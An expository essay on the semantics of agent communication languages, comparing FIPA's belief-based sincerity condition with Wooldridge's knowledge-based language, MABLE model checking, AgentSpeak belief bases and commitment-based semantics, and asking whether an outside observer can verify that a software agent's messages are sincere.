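Suppose travel-planner cancels a boat trip because weather-station has reported rain, and the day turns out dry. The passengers want refunds, and the travel firm wants to recover the cost from the station's operator. A faulty sensor and a deliberate lie would have produced the same message. Under FIPA's definition, the station violated the standard only if it lied, so the firm cannot tell from the message whether it has a complaint under the standard, even though it knows the report was false.

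Mentalists can reply that access can be arranged. An independent laboratory could examine agents in confidence before they enter a market, much as gambling regulators examine the software of slot machines. It would have the real but familiar burdens of repeating the work whenever an operator changed the program and getting some assurance that the operator was running the approved version. How much an inspector can establish also depends on whether the inspector has the source code, a log of the agent's states or only the messages.

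Checking sincerity from outside requires both access to the agent's internals and an agreed rule for identifying its beliefs, and either can be missing without the other. The laboratory could have every line of code and still be unable to begin, because it has no such rule. A perfect definition of belief would not help the travel firm if nobody let it see the station's memory. Critics who treat these two problems as one objection make it look as if disclosure or a better definition alone would solve everything.

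Singh's comparison with people also gives a reason to doubt his objection. People can't observe one another's beliefs, but they apply Searle's sincerity condition to one another all the time. They catch some liars through diaries, motives and conflicting stories, though they often fail. Hidden beliefs therefore make a sincerity rule hard to enforce, but not meaningless. Singh's practical point is still strongest for software that trades automatically with strangers, where the rule may give little protection because the injured party can rarely enforce it.

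### Bargaining and the demand for sincerity

Singh raised another objection that would apply even if everyone could read every agent's beliefs. He argued that Arcol's sincerity requirement makes the language unusable where people cannot take sincerity for granted, as in electronic commerce and any kind of negotiation.

Suppose a seller's agent would accept $4 for a box of plums but informs a buyer's agent that it cannot go below $6. The seller believes it can go lower, so it violates the sincerity condition on *inform*. If the buyer could check every statement the seller made about its limit, the seller would be worse off, because it would have to reveal the $4 or say nothing about its limit.

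FIPA noticed part of this problem. In a note for future extension under *accept-proposal*, it observed that negotiating parties may not unequivocally intend their opening bids, since an agent may bid one price and be prepared to accept another. Such a bid need not be insincere. A seller that offers the plums at $6 and is willing to sell at $6 has made an honest offer, even if it would also take $5. It would be dishonest if it added that it *cannot* go lower, but it can bargain without making that claim. A mentalist can therefore accommodate much ordinary haggling.

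Markets also depend on sincerity about other things. The buyer wants the seller to say that the plums were picked yesterday only if the seller believes they were. Many legal systems treat a knowingly false description of goods as fraud but are more tolerant of bluffing about the lowest price a seller would take. Singh's objection supports exempting certain subjects from the sincerity condition, but it doesn't show that traders would be better off with a language in which nobody has to believe what they assert.

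FIPA, however, attached the same sincerity condition to every *inform* message, whatever its content. To allow for bluffing, it would have needed a list of exempt subjects or a separate message type for statements that receivers should not take as sincere, and its library has neither. This objection is therefore a sound criticism of the scope of FIPA's rule, but it does not affect whether anyone can verify compliance where the rule applies.

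### A guide for designers or a test of their programs

A more general defence of mentalist semantics is that the definitions exist to help people build agents and need not also serve as a test. A programmer who reads FIPA's definition of *inform* learns to make the program consult *rain* before it sends a report, and learns when to use *confirm* or *disconfirm* instead. This guidance is useful even if no outsider inspects the result. The defence also fits the origins of FIPA ACL, since the team that built Artimis wrote both the definitions and the code.

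Some of what FIPA wrote supports this reading. The formal definitions appear in an annex titled "Informative", the standards term for explanatory material that is not binding. FIPA says there that its model of agents serves only to ground the stated meanings of messages and is not a proposed architecture. It also tells readers who are not mathematically inclined that they may skip the annex.

However, FIPA opens the same annex by calling it normative, meaning binding, and stating that agents which claim to conform "must behave in accordance with the definitions herein". It adds that readers may still treat the annex as informative, because the rest of the document already expresses everything in it. This does little to help the defence, because the definitions in the main text are also binding and include the same formulas about belief.

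FIPA required every agent to meet conditions for which it had no test. It states that the annex is binding and directly afterwards admits that it had not solved conformance testing. Wooldridge cites the 1997 version of the standard, five years older than the 2002 text, as evidence that the ACL community already recognised the importance of such testing.

A rule can be binding without an exact test. A witness who swears to something they believe to be false commits perjury, although no court can observe the belief directly. Judges and juries can infer it from evidence because they share an understanding of what it means for a person to believe something. They know, for instance, that a witness who fled the building probably believed it was on fire. FIPA gave inspectors no comparable account of belief in programs. The comparison with perjury therefore answers the complaint that beliefs are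 hidden, but not the complaint that nobody has specified what a program's beliefs are.

FIPA itself sometimes treated its formulas as guidance. An agent sends *subscribe* to ask another agent for continuing updates, such as the exchange rate between francs and dollars. Formally, an agent that sends *cancel* tells the receiver that it no longer intends an action. In a footnote, FIPA recommends using *cancel* to end a subscription, even though the formal model might not properly capture what this involves. Programmers who follow this advice will understand one another, but their agents might fail a conformance test based strictly on the formula.

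The defence works for a semantics that people use as a guide. Cooperative programmers can learn from it, and a team can use it to find mistakes in its own agents. But the defence does not work for FIPA's standard as written, because FIPA also wanted the definitions to govern agents from different owners, and the travel firm cannot use a guide to find out whether it was lied to.

Pitt and Mamdani (1999), in *A Protocol-Based Semantics for an Agent Communication Language*, proposed separating these two roles. They argued that using mental attitudes to define the meanings of messages has fundamental limitations, and offered a general framework based instead on protocols, which are sets of rules about which messages may follow which. Their account keeps mental attitudes inside the agent, where they connect what it thinks about a message's content with how it responds. Pitt and Mamdani demonstrated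 this with two agents designed around beliefs, desires and intentions.

FIPA also has protocols, but describes them as plans worked out in advance from messages that already have meanings. Pitt and Mamdani instead start with the protocol and use it to give the messages their meaning. If a protocol allows only *inform* or *refuse* in reply to a question, and weather-station replies with a bid for 50 boxes of plums, anyone with a copy of the exchange can point to the violation. But if the station replies that it is raining while *rain* is 0, it has still followed the protocol. Rules about the order and type of messages are easy to check from outside because they leave out the sender's belief, so a station could lie in answer to every question without breaking them.

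## The reply that belief can be defined by program states

Instead of setting rules about the order of messages, a semantics can keep a condition on the sender but state it in terms that an inspector can look up in a program. Such a semantics is *grounded*, meaning that it defines words such as "knows" exactly in terms of program states. Wooldridge built his 1999 language this way and offered it as a proof of concept rather than a new standard.

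### What a program knows

At any moment, an agent has access only to its local state, which consists of its position in the program and the contents of its memory. Many states of the whole system can share one local state, differing only in other agents' memories or in the outside world. The agent cannot tell such states apart, and it knows φ if φ holds in all of them.

```
K_i φ holds in state s if and only if
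   φ holds in every reachable state
   in which agent i has the same local state as in s
```

Weather-station always knows the value of its own variable *rain*, because a different value would make a different local state. It does not know whether travel-planner has booked a boat if its memory would be the same either way. The agent needs no variable named φ and no database entry for φ. The definition therefore fits any program whose states one can describe, and nobody has to search the code for beliefs.

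The language has four message types, each with a condition on what the sender knows.

| Message | What the sender must know |
|---|---|
| inform φ | that φ is true |
| ask-whether φ | neither that φ is true nor that it is false |
| commit α, φ | that it will do α before φ becomes true |
| refrain α, φ | that it will not do α until φ becomes true |

Wooldridge included the last two because he thought agents needed messages for making promises, and he found none in KQML or FIPA ACL. His *inform* has no relevance condition, so a seller may restate an agreed price of $5 repeatedly. But an agent would breach the condition on questions if it tested a stranger's reliability by asking something it already knew.

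### Eight lines of code

Wooldridge's example is a short program for agent i, which sends messages to agent j. The variable x is in i's memory.

```
0   x := 5
1   if x = 5, go to 3
2   inform j that x ≠ 5
3   promise j not to send "x > 6" until x = 7
4   if x > 6, go to 7
5   x := x + 1
6   go to 4
7   inform j that x > 6
```

Line 0 sets x to 5, so the test on line 1 succeeds and the program jumps to line 3. Because it skips line 2, the agent never sends the message and cannot breach the sincerity condition. A different starting value would not cause a breach either, since the program would reach line 2 only if x were not 5, which would make the message true.

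Line 3 is a *refrain* message. To conform, i must know, when it makes the promise, that it will keep it. The program reaches line 3 only when x is 5, and from there it can run in only one way: it raises x to 6, returns to the test on line 4, raises x to 7 and leaves the loop. Only line 7 sends the message i promised to hold back, and by then x is 7. So i knows that it will keep its promise, although nothing in its memory describes the future. At line 7, i also knows that x is 7, because x is its own variable. It therefore knows that x is greater than 6, so the last message conforms.

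Suppose a programmer mistypes line 4 as "if x > 5, go to 7". The loop now ends when x is 6, and line 7 informs j that x is greater than 6. This is false, so i cannot know it, and the message is a breach. The promise on line 3 is an earlier breach, because i promises to wait until x reaches 7 when its own code ensures that it will not.

The original program gives a different result if x starts at 8. The program passes through line 2 and truthfully reports that x is not 5. It makes its promise, jumps straight to line 7 and truthfully reports that x is greater than 6. Both reports conform, but the promise does not, because x never equals 7.

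A reader can trace these eight lines by hand because they allow only one sequence of events. For larger programs, Wooldridge's method is to derive a formula that describes everything the system can do and then prove that the conditions on messages follow from it. He calls the proof for the example straightforward but lengthy, and only sketches it. His logic contains all of first-order logic, so no procedure can settle every such question. A machine could always reach an answer for his verifiable frameworks of 1998, but they could express much less.

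### Honest mistakes as breaches

Unlike belief in FIPA's semantics, knowledge in this sense is always true. An agent knows φ only if φ is true in every state where the agent has the same local state, and that includes the state it is in. An agent that sends a false *inform* therefore violates the language's semantics, even if it had good reason to believe the message.

Suppose weather-station's sensor occasionally sticks in the wet position. Some reachable states then have *rain* at 1 and a dry sky, and the station cannot distinguish them from states in which it really is raining. The station therefore never knows that it is raining, so all its reports of rain are breaches, even the true ones. A perfect sensor would not be enough either, because the rain might stop between the reading and the report. The station could safely report "my sensor reads wet", which concerns its own memory, but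 a customer planning a boat trip wants to know about the weather.

Knowledge does not guarantee sincerity in the ordinary sense either. A station could be in a test chamber where the sprinklers never stop, with a bug that keeps its variable *rain* at 0. It leaves its roof vents open, as it would on a dry day, but reports rain. Under the definition, it knows that it is raining because every reachable state is wet, but the rest of its behavior suggests that it takes the weather to be dry.

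The verdict also depends on how the inspector describes the station's surroundings. In Wooldridge's model, the state of the system consists only of the states of its agents, so the sky and the sensor must be modelled as additional programs. The station will pass if the inspector writes a sensor that never fails and a sky that doesn't change until the station has reported, but it will fail if the inspector includes the sticking fault.

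Wooldridge's definition does, however, sometimes let an outsider prove a breach. A false report is a violation whether it comes from a faulty sensor or a lie, so the travel firm that cancelled a boat trip needs only the message and evidence that the weather was dry. A true report doesn't prove compliance, because the station may have been right by luck. The condition has become something like a guarantee of accuracy, which a buyer of weather reports may well prefer, but it differs from the requirement FIPA wrote.

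### Beliefs that can be wrong

In *Model Checking for Multiagent Systems*, Wooldridge, Huget and colleagues (2006) returned to belief. They describe MABLE, a programming language that resembles C but gives each agent a stored set of beliefs, along with desires and intentions. An agent believes that the variable `a` equals 10 if `a == 10` is in its set of beliefs. The programmer can put it there directly with `assert((believe agent1 (a == 10)))`, where `==` tests for equality.

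An agent can also acquire a belief by executing an *observe* statement, which copies the current value of a variable in the agent's surroundings. If another agent changes the variable afterwards, the belief goes out of date. A station that observed rain at 08:00 and reported it at 08:05, after the shower had passed, would send a false message that it still believed. Honesty and truthfulness can therefore differ in MABLE, which they could not in the 1999 language.

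To test sincerity, Wooldridge and colleagues wrote two small agents. Agent1 begins by asserting the beliefs that a is 10, b is 2 and c is 5. It picks one at random and informs agent2 of it. Agent2 does the same with three beliefs of its own. The programmer then adds the sincerity condition for one of these messages as a claim about the system.

```
claim [] (
   (happens agent1 send(inform agent2 of (a == 10));)
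   -> (believe agent1 (a == 10)) );
```

The square brackets mean "always", and *happens* marks the statement an agent is about to perform. So the claim is that whenever agent1 is about to inform agent2 that a is 10, agent1 believes that a is 10.

The MABLE compiler translates the agents and the claim into a form that SPIN can process. SPIN is a model checker, a program that checks every possible run of a system against a claim. If a run violates the claim, SPIN stops and reports that run as a counterexample. If there is none, it has proved the claim for that system. Here the agents can choose their messages in nine combinations, and within each combination they can act in different orders. SPIN checked all of these runs and found no violation.

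Wooldridge and colleagues then deleted the statement that gives agent1 its belief about a, and set the precondition on sending to "true", which is always met. The claim then failed, because in some runs agent1 selects the message about a and sends it without holding that belief.

The check is narrower than FIPA's definition in some respects. It covers only one of the example's six messages, so a full test would need a claim for each. It also omits the relevance condition, though a programmer could write much of that condition as a further claim because MABLE allows beliefs about other agents' beliefs.

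MABLE also defines belief more narrowly than FIPA does. FIPA's agents believe whatever follows from their beliefs, whereas MABLE checks whether a particular fact is in a set, and its compiler turns each condition about a variable into a separate proposition. An agent whose only belief is that a is 10 would therefore fail a sincerity check if it informed another agent that a is greater than 5, although that would not ordinarily be called a lie. The designer has to accept such results or add the missing beliefs by hand.

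### Preventing insincere messages and proving their absence

The failed check needed two changes because MABLE has another way to keep agents sincere. Programmers define the message types in a separate file and give each type a precondition. If the precondition of *inform* is that the sender believes the content, a send statement waits until the sender believes it. If the precondition is "true", the statement sends the message at once. The table shows what happens when agent1 picks the message about a.

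| | Sending waits for the belief | Sending goes ahead at once |
|---|---|---|
| Agent1 has the belief | Sincere message | Sincere message |
| Agent1 lacks the belief | No message, and agent1 waits | Insincere message |

Enforcement, in the left-hand column, stops every insincere message, but it can also stop the program. If agent1 picks the message about a and never acquires the belief, it waits forever. Agent2 sends its own message and then waits forever to hear from agent1. A designer who relies on enforcement must therefore also verify that the agents always finish their work.

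Verification matters most in the right-hand column, where the program is free to send anything and may send something it does not believe. Wooldridge and colleagues expected most applications to be of this kind. A model checker determines whether the program ever does so before anyone uses it, but it needs all the code and has to cover all the runs. Enforcement requires no search, but it does require control of the machinery that sends the messages. A market operator would have that control if it ran every trader's agent on its own computers, but a buyer's firm does not have it over a seller's agent.

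Both methods compare a message with the belief set without considering how a belief got there. Nothing in the published example sets a to 10. Agent1 believes that a = 10 because an *assert* statement put that belief in the set. A dishonest programmer could implement the rule "the station believes whatever it is about to send" by placing such a statement just before each lie, and the program would pass the check and satisfy the precondition.

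MABLE offers a partial remedy, because claims can also link beliefs to conduct. A standards body could require weather-station to satisfy the claim that whenever it believes it is raining, it eventually closes its greenhouse vents. A station that planted this belief in order to lie would then have to close its vents on sunny days. Each such claim adds to the drawbacks of planting a false belief, but somebody has to decide which claims are enough, and many programs may have no conduct that is as easy to link to a belief.

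### Belief as an entry in a belief base

AgentSpeak is a language for writing agents in terms of beliefs, goals and plans. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (Vieira, Moreira and colleagues, 2007) sets out exact rules for how its agents process messages. Every AgentSpeak agent has a belief base, and believing something means having it in that base. Each entry can be labelled with its source: *percept* if the agent perceived it, *self* if the agent added it, or the name of another agent that supplied it.

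In an example from Vieira and colleagues, a robot in a helicopter, r1, sees a fire spreading south and tells r2, the commander on the ground. The commander stores `spreading(south)[r1]`. The `[r1]` label suggests that r1 believed the report when sending it, but Vieira and colleagues call this "an indication only, unless agent veracity is guaranteed". Under FIPA's Property 5, r2 would have concluded outright that r1 believed the report.

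AgentSpeak's own rules do not guarantee veracity. When an agent sends a *tell*, the interpreter puts the message in its outbox without checking the belief base, so r1's programmer could write a plan that sends the commander in the wrong direction. But when an agent accepts a question about whether b is true, the interpreter composes the answer, a *tell* if b is in the belief base and an *untell* if it is not. An AgentSpeak agent can therefore assert something it does not believe when it volunteers information, but not when the interpreter composes its answer to a question.

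Jason, an interpreter for the language, works similarly. Its documentation explains *tell* by the change the sender expects in the receiver's belief base, and sets no condition on what the sender believes. An agent normally answers questions automatically from its own beliefs, but programmers can redefine what the message types do, so these answers are sure to be sincere only if nobody has changed the default.

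Because an agent's beliefs are stored in its belief base, one can still prove things about them. Vieira and colleagues prove that two agents with the same three plans can reach a shared belief, where each believes b and believes that the other believes it. Under one of the plans, an agent tells the other b only if b is already in its own belief base, so the programmer has written a sincerity condition by hand.

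Another plan is for an agent that wants to share b but does not believe it. The agent adds b to its own belief base, with the label *self*, and then tells the other agent. In the proof, the agent that starts the exchange is in this position. It acquires the belief without evidence, because it has the goal of sharing it. Its message would then pass any sincerity check that compared the message with the agent's belief base. Vieira and colleagues wanted to show that the language can express cooperation and intended no deception, but their plan performs the same steps as the dishonest programmer's.

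### The price of a definite answer

All these methods start from the program, so an observer without the code can't use them. Wooldridge (2000), in *Semantic issues in the verification of agent communication languages*, wanted an independent observer to be able to determine conformance. But his 1999 paper takes the agent's program as given, and MABLE's compiler requires the complete code of every agent in the system.

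The program must also be small enough to search. MABLE accepts only closed systems with finitely many states, so a program cannot take outside input while it runs, and the designer must model its surroundings as another agent. Wooldridge and colleagues considered a richer, Java-like language but rejected it because the number of states would almost certainly have made verification impossible.

The larger example has three agents and about 250 lines of code. A manager announces a task and two bidders respond, with 225 possible combinations of starting limits and prices. Checking each of two properties took about six minutes on a 500 MHz computer. Computers are much faster now, but the number of states can multiply with every variable a programmer adds, and a real trading agent has far more than 250 lines.

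The program the model checker examines is also not the one a firm would run. Wooldridge and colleagues planned to generate Java programs automatically from verified MABLE systems, and thought they could then "plausibly (if not entirely accurately)" claim that the Java programs respected FIPA's semantics. The reservation is fair, because the proof applies to the MABLE version, and an error in translation could produce a Java program that violates the semantics.

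In *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Singh objected that nobody can uniformly determine the beliefs and intentions of independent agents with different designs. Vieira and colleagues reply that their approach, used within a language such as AgentSpeak, has none of the drawbacks Singh pointed out. They are partly right. AgentSpeak fixes what belief is, so a programmer cannot make an agent comply just by adding a comment to its code, and two inspectors who examine the same belief base will agree on what is in it.

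Defining belief uniformly across agents is harder. An AgentSpeak belief is an entry in a belief base, a MABLE belief is a member of a set of facts, and an old database wrapped in translating code has neither. Vieira and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is formally limited to AgentSpeak agents and that such proofs are impossible for the wrapped database. A standards body that required everyone to use AgentSpeak would defeat the purpose of agent communication languages, which exist because people write their agents in different languages.

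Singh (1998), in *Agent Communication Languages*, described a tension between having one standard and allowing dialects. Defining belief separately for each programming language produces dialects, each with its own sincerity condition for *inform*. Accepting this reply therefore means accepting most of Singh's argument about heterogeneous agents.

Wooldridge's definition of knowledge does better on this point because it applies in the same way to a Java program, an AgentSpeak agent and a wrapped database, and it leaves the programmer no choice about what the agent knows once the program and its surroundings have been described. But it does this by replacing belief with knowledge, which implies truth. FIPA's sincerity condition needs a single account of belief that allows for false beliefs and covers programs of every design, and none of these proposals provides one.

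The reply does not seem to have changed Singh's mind. Slides by Singh (2018) for a university course, *Service-Oriented Computing*, still describe compliance as "impossible under mentalism". That is too strong as a general claim, since SPIN verified that agent1 complied with a condition about belief and detected the breach when the belief was missing. The claim is much closer to the truth for agents from rival firms, since the travel firm cannot see weather-station's code or influence which language its operator uses. Of the definitions here, only Wooldridge's would help the travel firm, because a false report would prove a breach. However, that definition would treat an honest operator with a faulty sensor the same as a liar.

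## The view that a message creates public commitments

Supporters of a commitment-based semantics deliberately accept that result. They define a message by what its sender owes other agents by sending it. Under this definition, a false report of rain is a breach regardless of what the station's memory contained, so the travel firm can establish the breach without the station's code or a theory of how programs hold beliefs.

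Singh argued for this view from the way people already treat public acts. Someone who raises a hand at an auction has made a bid, whether or not they meant to. A shopper who clicks "submit" has authorised a credit card charge, whatever they believed at the time. Under FIPA's definitions, an insincere agent may not have informed anyone of anything. For Singh, the act takes place regardless, and the agent has to answer for it. *A social approach to communication in multiagent systems* (Colombetti, Fornara and Verdicchio, 2004) likewise defines the meaning of messages by the changes they make in the relationships between agents. It treats commitment as a primitive concept rather than building it from beliefs and intentions.

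### Debtor, creditor, context and condition

Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, defines a social commitment as a relation between three agents and a proposition.

```
C(x, y, G, p)

x   the debtor, who has the commitment
y   the creditor, to whom x has it
G   the context group, within which x has it
p   the discharge condition, which x is committed to
```

The creditor and the beneficiary of a commitment can be different parties. Singh's *Commitments in multiagent systems* gives the example of a shipper who commits to a merchant to deliver a package to a customer. The merchant is the creditor, and the customer appears only in the discharge condition. The context group, which might be an online marketplace such as eBay, settles disputes, supplies the rules under which the commitment arises, and can itself be a debtor or creditor.

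Whether p holds depends on the facts, not on the debtor's opinion, but p can itself be about somebody's state of mind. Singh contrasts a commitment to make the sky green with a commitment to make the sky *appear* green to the creditor, which succeed under different conditions. A commitment can therefore be public even if its discharge condition concerns something private.

Many commitments are also conditional. A buyer may commit to pay if the goods arrive. Chopra and Singh say that this commitment *detaches* when the goods arrive, leaving the buyer unconditionally committed to pay. Payment satisfies the commitment. If the goods arrive and the buyer never pays, the buyer has violated it. If neither the goods nor the payment ever arrives, it expires and nobody is at fault.

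A social commitment differs from the commitment in Smith and Cohen's account of an attempt, which is an agent's own persistence with a goal. For example, an airline that sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats has a social commitment to every ticket holder, but it cannot have the goal of boarding them all. It may be confident that at least 20 will not turn up.

The idea that people acquire commitments by speaking also appears in the study of argument. In *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), the philosophers Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe examined how participants in a discussion take on and drop commitments. Someone who asserts a claim generally has to defend or withdraw it when another participant challenges it, even if they never believed it. Walton and Krabbe distinguished such commitments to propositions from commitments to actions, like the one a promise creates.

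Singh drew on Walton and Krabbe's book and on work by Rosaria Conte and Cristiano Castelfranchi. He said his own definition differed from theirs by including a context group and metacommitments, which are commitments about other commitments, such as a marketplace rule that sellers must honour accepted bids. In *Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments* (2008), Singh later worked out a logic for two kinds of commitment that closely match Walton and Krabbe's. In a dialectical commitment, the debtor takes a position on a supposed fact, perhaps only for the sake of argument. In a practical commitment, the debtor has to bring something about.

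### Changing a commitment, and getting out of one

Agents can do six things with a commitment.

| Operation | Effect | Who performs it |
|---|---|---|
| create | The commitment comes into existence | The debtor |
| discharge | The condition comes true, which satisfies the commitment | The debtor, by bringing the condition about |
| cancel | The debtor withdraws | The debtor, subject to rules |
| release | The debtor no longer owes anything, without having succeeded or failed | The creditor or the context group |
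| delegate | Another agent becomes the debtor | The new debtor or the context group |
| assign | Another agent becomes the creditor | The present creditor, if authorised, or the context group |

An agent can usually perform any of these operations except discharge just by sending a message. A seller creates a commitment to deliver plums by saying that it will deliver them, but saying that it has delivered them does not discharge the commitment. In course slides, Singh notes that a debtor who delegates a commitment "remains ultimately responsible", so a seller whose haulier loses the plums still has to answer to the buyer.

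Cancelling needs its own rules because a creditor could not rely on a commitment that the debtor could drop at will. A ban on cancelling would be too rigid, since agents sometimes cannot keep their commitments and sometimes have good reason not to. Singh therefore lets each group set a cancellation policy. Policies can range from making a commitment irrevocable to letting the debtor cancel it freely, and most useful ones fall in between. For example, a buyer might be allowed to cancel its commitment to pay only after the seller has cancelled its commitment to deliver.

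In the later essay, Singh holds that a debtor can always cancel a commitment, but that the context group may penalize it for doing so. If a tsunami destroys a supplier's factory, the merchant can cancel an order, refund the customer and expect no penalty, but a merchant who cancels because the price has gone up may lose the right to trade in the marketplace. Singh also counts an agent as compliant only if it discharges every commitment whose prior condition has come true, so a debtor cannot clear its record by cancelling at the last minute.

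Fornara and Colombetti (2002), in *Operational Specification of a Commitment-Based Agent Communication Language*, give the debtor less freedom than Singh does, allowing only the creditor to cancel an existing commitment. A seller who announces that a deal is off is therefore still committed, and will be in breach if the delivery date passes without a delivery. The creditor usually ends up with a grievance under either rule, but under Singh's the grievance can begin with the announcement.

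Singh and Castelfranchi also disagree about how commitments begin. According to Singh, Castelfranchi thinks that a commitment should exist only once the creditor has accepted it, because otherwise an agent could "commit" to harming someone. Singh replies that a merchant's offer is valid as soon as the merchant makes it, and that a customer can say nothing for days and then buy. Creditors who do not want a commitment can ignore it or release the debtor. Singh's reply works for offers, where the creditor loses nothing by having the option, and not requiring acceptance reduces the number of messages.

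### Three commitments in one assertion

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas held that a speaker implicitly claims that each utterance is true, that it is sincere, and that the speaker is justified in making it. A listener can challenge any of these claims. Singh turned each one into a commitment that x takes on when x informs y of p within group G.

```
inform(x, y, p)
   truth:      C(x, y, G, p)
   sincerity:  C(x, y, G, B_x p)
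   grounds:    C(x, G, G, inform(x, y, p) ⤳ p)
```

When weather-station tells travel-planner that it is raining, weather-station makes three commitments. The first is that it is raining, and the second is that weather-station believes it is raining. The third is made to the whole group, and Singh explains it as a commitment that the sender has reason to know what it says.

The formula for grounds is stricter than that explanation. Singh defines the wavy arrow so that p must be true in every state similar to one in which x sends this message, including states that never occur. A station whose sensor sometimes sticks would therefore be in breach even when its report was true, as it would be under Wooldridge's definition of knowledge. Yet a person in the station's position might have had good reason to believe the sensor.

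The sincerity commitment contains B_x p, which FIPA had made a precondition of *inform*. Under Singh's semantics, the sender can send the message without believing p, but it then breaches its commitment to the receiver. The breach is still hard for an observer to establish because it depends on what the sender believes.

Singh distinguished levels of verifiability. The truth commitment is the easiest to check, because anyone can challenge the claimed fact. An authority such as the marketplace can settle questions about its own rules. To check a commitment about a mental state, an observer must infer the agent's beliefs from its other messages and actions, for example by catching it making contradictory statements at about the same time. Singh thought observers could not do this reliably without "significant assumptions about the agent's design and behavior", and concluded that the subjective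 part of the meaning "cannot be used in open environments". He wanted designers to rely on truth and grounds when building and testing protocols.

His semantics therefore keeps sincerity as part of what an assertion means but gives up on enforcing it among strangers. This is a more candid position than FIPA's, which made sincerity binding and left the question of how to test it for later. Commitments thus leave the problem of verifying sincerity unsolved, but they add two further obligations, one of which, truth, is far easier to check. A marketplace that wants some protection against insincerity can instead add a public rule, such as requiring sellers to quote every buyer the same price within a given hour.

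Singh's treatment of requests is less successful. In his formula for a request, the receiver is committed to doing what the sender asks, although he writes only that the sender expects the receiver to commit. Taken literally, the formula would let any agent commit any other to an action by asking for it. Chopra and Singh later listed committing another agent as an error for designers to avoid, because it violates that agent's autonomy.

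### Inform, request and promise as operations

In *Defining Interaction Protocols using a Commitment-based Agent Communication Language*, Fornara and Colombetti (2003) solved this problem by giving commitments a life cycle. They treat a commitment as a record in a computer, with a state that changes as events occur.

```
C(state, debtor, creditor, content | condition)
```

A new commitment is *unset*, meaning the debtor has not yet agreed to it. It becomes *pending* when the debtor agrees, and *active* when its condition comes true. An active commitment ends as *fulfilled* if its content comes true and as *violated* if it turns out false. A commitment becomes *cancelled* if its condition fails or if, while it is unset, the debtor rejects it or does not answer within the time limit.

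In the definitions of the three basic messages, P is the content, Q is the condition, and TRUE is a condition that always holds.

```
inform(a, b, P)
   make C(unset, a, b, P | TRUE), then set it to pending

request(a, b, P, Q)
   make C(unset, b, a, P | Q)

promise(a, b, P, Q)
   make C(unset, a, b, P | Q), then set it to pending
```

When agent a informs agent b of P, the condition already holds, so the commitment passes straight through *pending* and becomes active. Agent a is now committed to b that P is true. When a requests something of b, b becomes the debtor of an unset commitment, which does not bind b. Agent b can accept it, reject it or do what a has asked. A question is a request that b inform a of something. A proposal combines a request with a promise, as when a buyer asks for plums and promises to pay if the seller agrees to deliver them.

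None of these definitions mentions belief or intention. Fornara and Colombetti keep Searle's essential condition on promises, that the words count as taking on an obligation, and leave out his sincerity condition, which is the reverse of what FIPA had done. In *A Communicative Act Library in the context of Artificial Institutions*, Fornara, Viganò and Colombetti applied the approach to FIPA's message names and found that *confirm* and *disconfirm* did not fit, because they depend on what the sender thinks the receiver believes.

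In the 2002 version, Fornara and Colombetti gave *inform* and an unconditional *promise* the same definition, so a seller that says it will deliver on Friday has the same commitment whether it is predicting the delivery or promising it. They noticed this and suggested that the difference between predicting and promising might matter for how people deal with violations. Fornara and colleagues later required the content of *inform* to be a proposition and the content of *promise* to be an action, and cited Walton and Krabbe for the view that the two kinds of commitment differ. They left detailed treatment of this difference to other work.

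These definitions also let a seller use an *inform* to restate an agreed price, even if the buyer already knows it. The restatement puts on record a claim that the buyer can hold the seller to.

### A quoted price, from message to outcome

Convention determines what a quoted price commits a seller to. Singh points out that a stockbroker's quote reports only the last price at which a share traded, while a merchant's quote is normally an offer to sell. An offer of supplies to a business may be valid for 30 days and an airline fare for a minute. If a seller states these terms in a promise, the two sides have less to disagree about later.

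Suppose on Monday at 09:00 a seller promises a buyer 50 boxes of plums at $5 a box if the buyer orders by noon on Wednesday. Fornara and Colombetti's notation represents each part of the promise as a statement with a time period attached.

```
promise(seller, buyer, P, Q)

P   the seller supplies 50 boxes at $5 each,
    at some moment from Monday 09:00 to Friday 12:00
Q   the buyer orders them,
    at some moment from Monday 09:00 to Wednesday 12:00
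```

Each statement starts out undefined, and once it becomes true or false, it cannot change. The table traces the commitment up to its breach.

| Event | What changes | State of the commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00: the seller sends the promise | P and Q are both undefined | unset, then at once pending |
| Tuesday 15:00: the buyer orders | Q becomes true | active |
| Thursday 10:00: the seller says the price is now $6 | nothing | active |
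| Friday 12:00: the seller has supplied nothing at $5 | P becomes false | violated |

The message on Thursday does not release the seller from its commitment, because only the creditor can cancel it. It also does not put the seller in breach, because the seller could still deliver at $5 on Friday morning.

If the seller delivers at $5 on Thursday, P becomes true and the commitment is fulfilled. If the buyer has not ordered by noon on Wednesday, Q becomes false and the commitment is cancelled, so the seller can charge any price. If the seller delivers on Monday afternoon, before any order, the commitment goes straight from pending to fulfilled. A protocol that fixed the order of messages might treat that early delivery as an error, even though the buyer has what the seller promised.

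Fornara and Colombetti define when a commitment is violated but leave penalties to others. Chopra and Singh describe one remedy, a second commitment whose condition is the violation of the first. On Monday the seller could also have promised a discount on the buyer's next order if it broke its commitment about the plums. That promise would stay pending until noon on Friday and then become active.

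To apply the table automatically, Fornara and Colombetti assume a "notifier" that updates each statement when the facts change. Someone has to supply those facts, and an observer who sees the messages but not whether the goods arrive may miss a breach.

The table does not record the seller's intentions. The commitment goes through the same states whether the seller quoted $5 in good faith and then lost its crop, or never intended to sell at $5 and only wanted to keep the buyer away from a rival. If the buyer never orders, the dishonest seller has breached no commitment under Fornara and Colombetti's definitions. Under Singh's semantics, a promise includes a commitment that the sender intends to do what it promises, so the dishonest seller is in breach from Monday morning, although the buyer would have trouble proving it.

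### Why a lie and a mistake count alike

The same holds for assertions. A false report of rain violates the truth commitment whether the cause is a stuck sensor or a lie.

Singh defends this with the example of a trustworthy friend who promises a ride to the airport but forgets or has an emergency, and does not appear. People would still say that the friend broke the promise, though they might forgive it. Singh thinks that observers should be able to make this elementary judgement from what they can see. If the definition of a breach included the debtor's beliefs and goals, they would need access to the debtor's mind. He adds that any later inquiry into what the parties believed must start from an agreed fact, here that the ride did not come. Fornara and Colombetti argue similarly that public commitments let every agent establish objectively whether another has violated an agreement.

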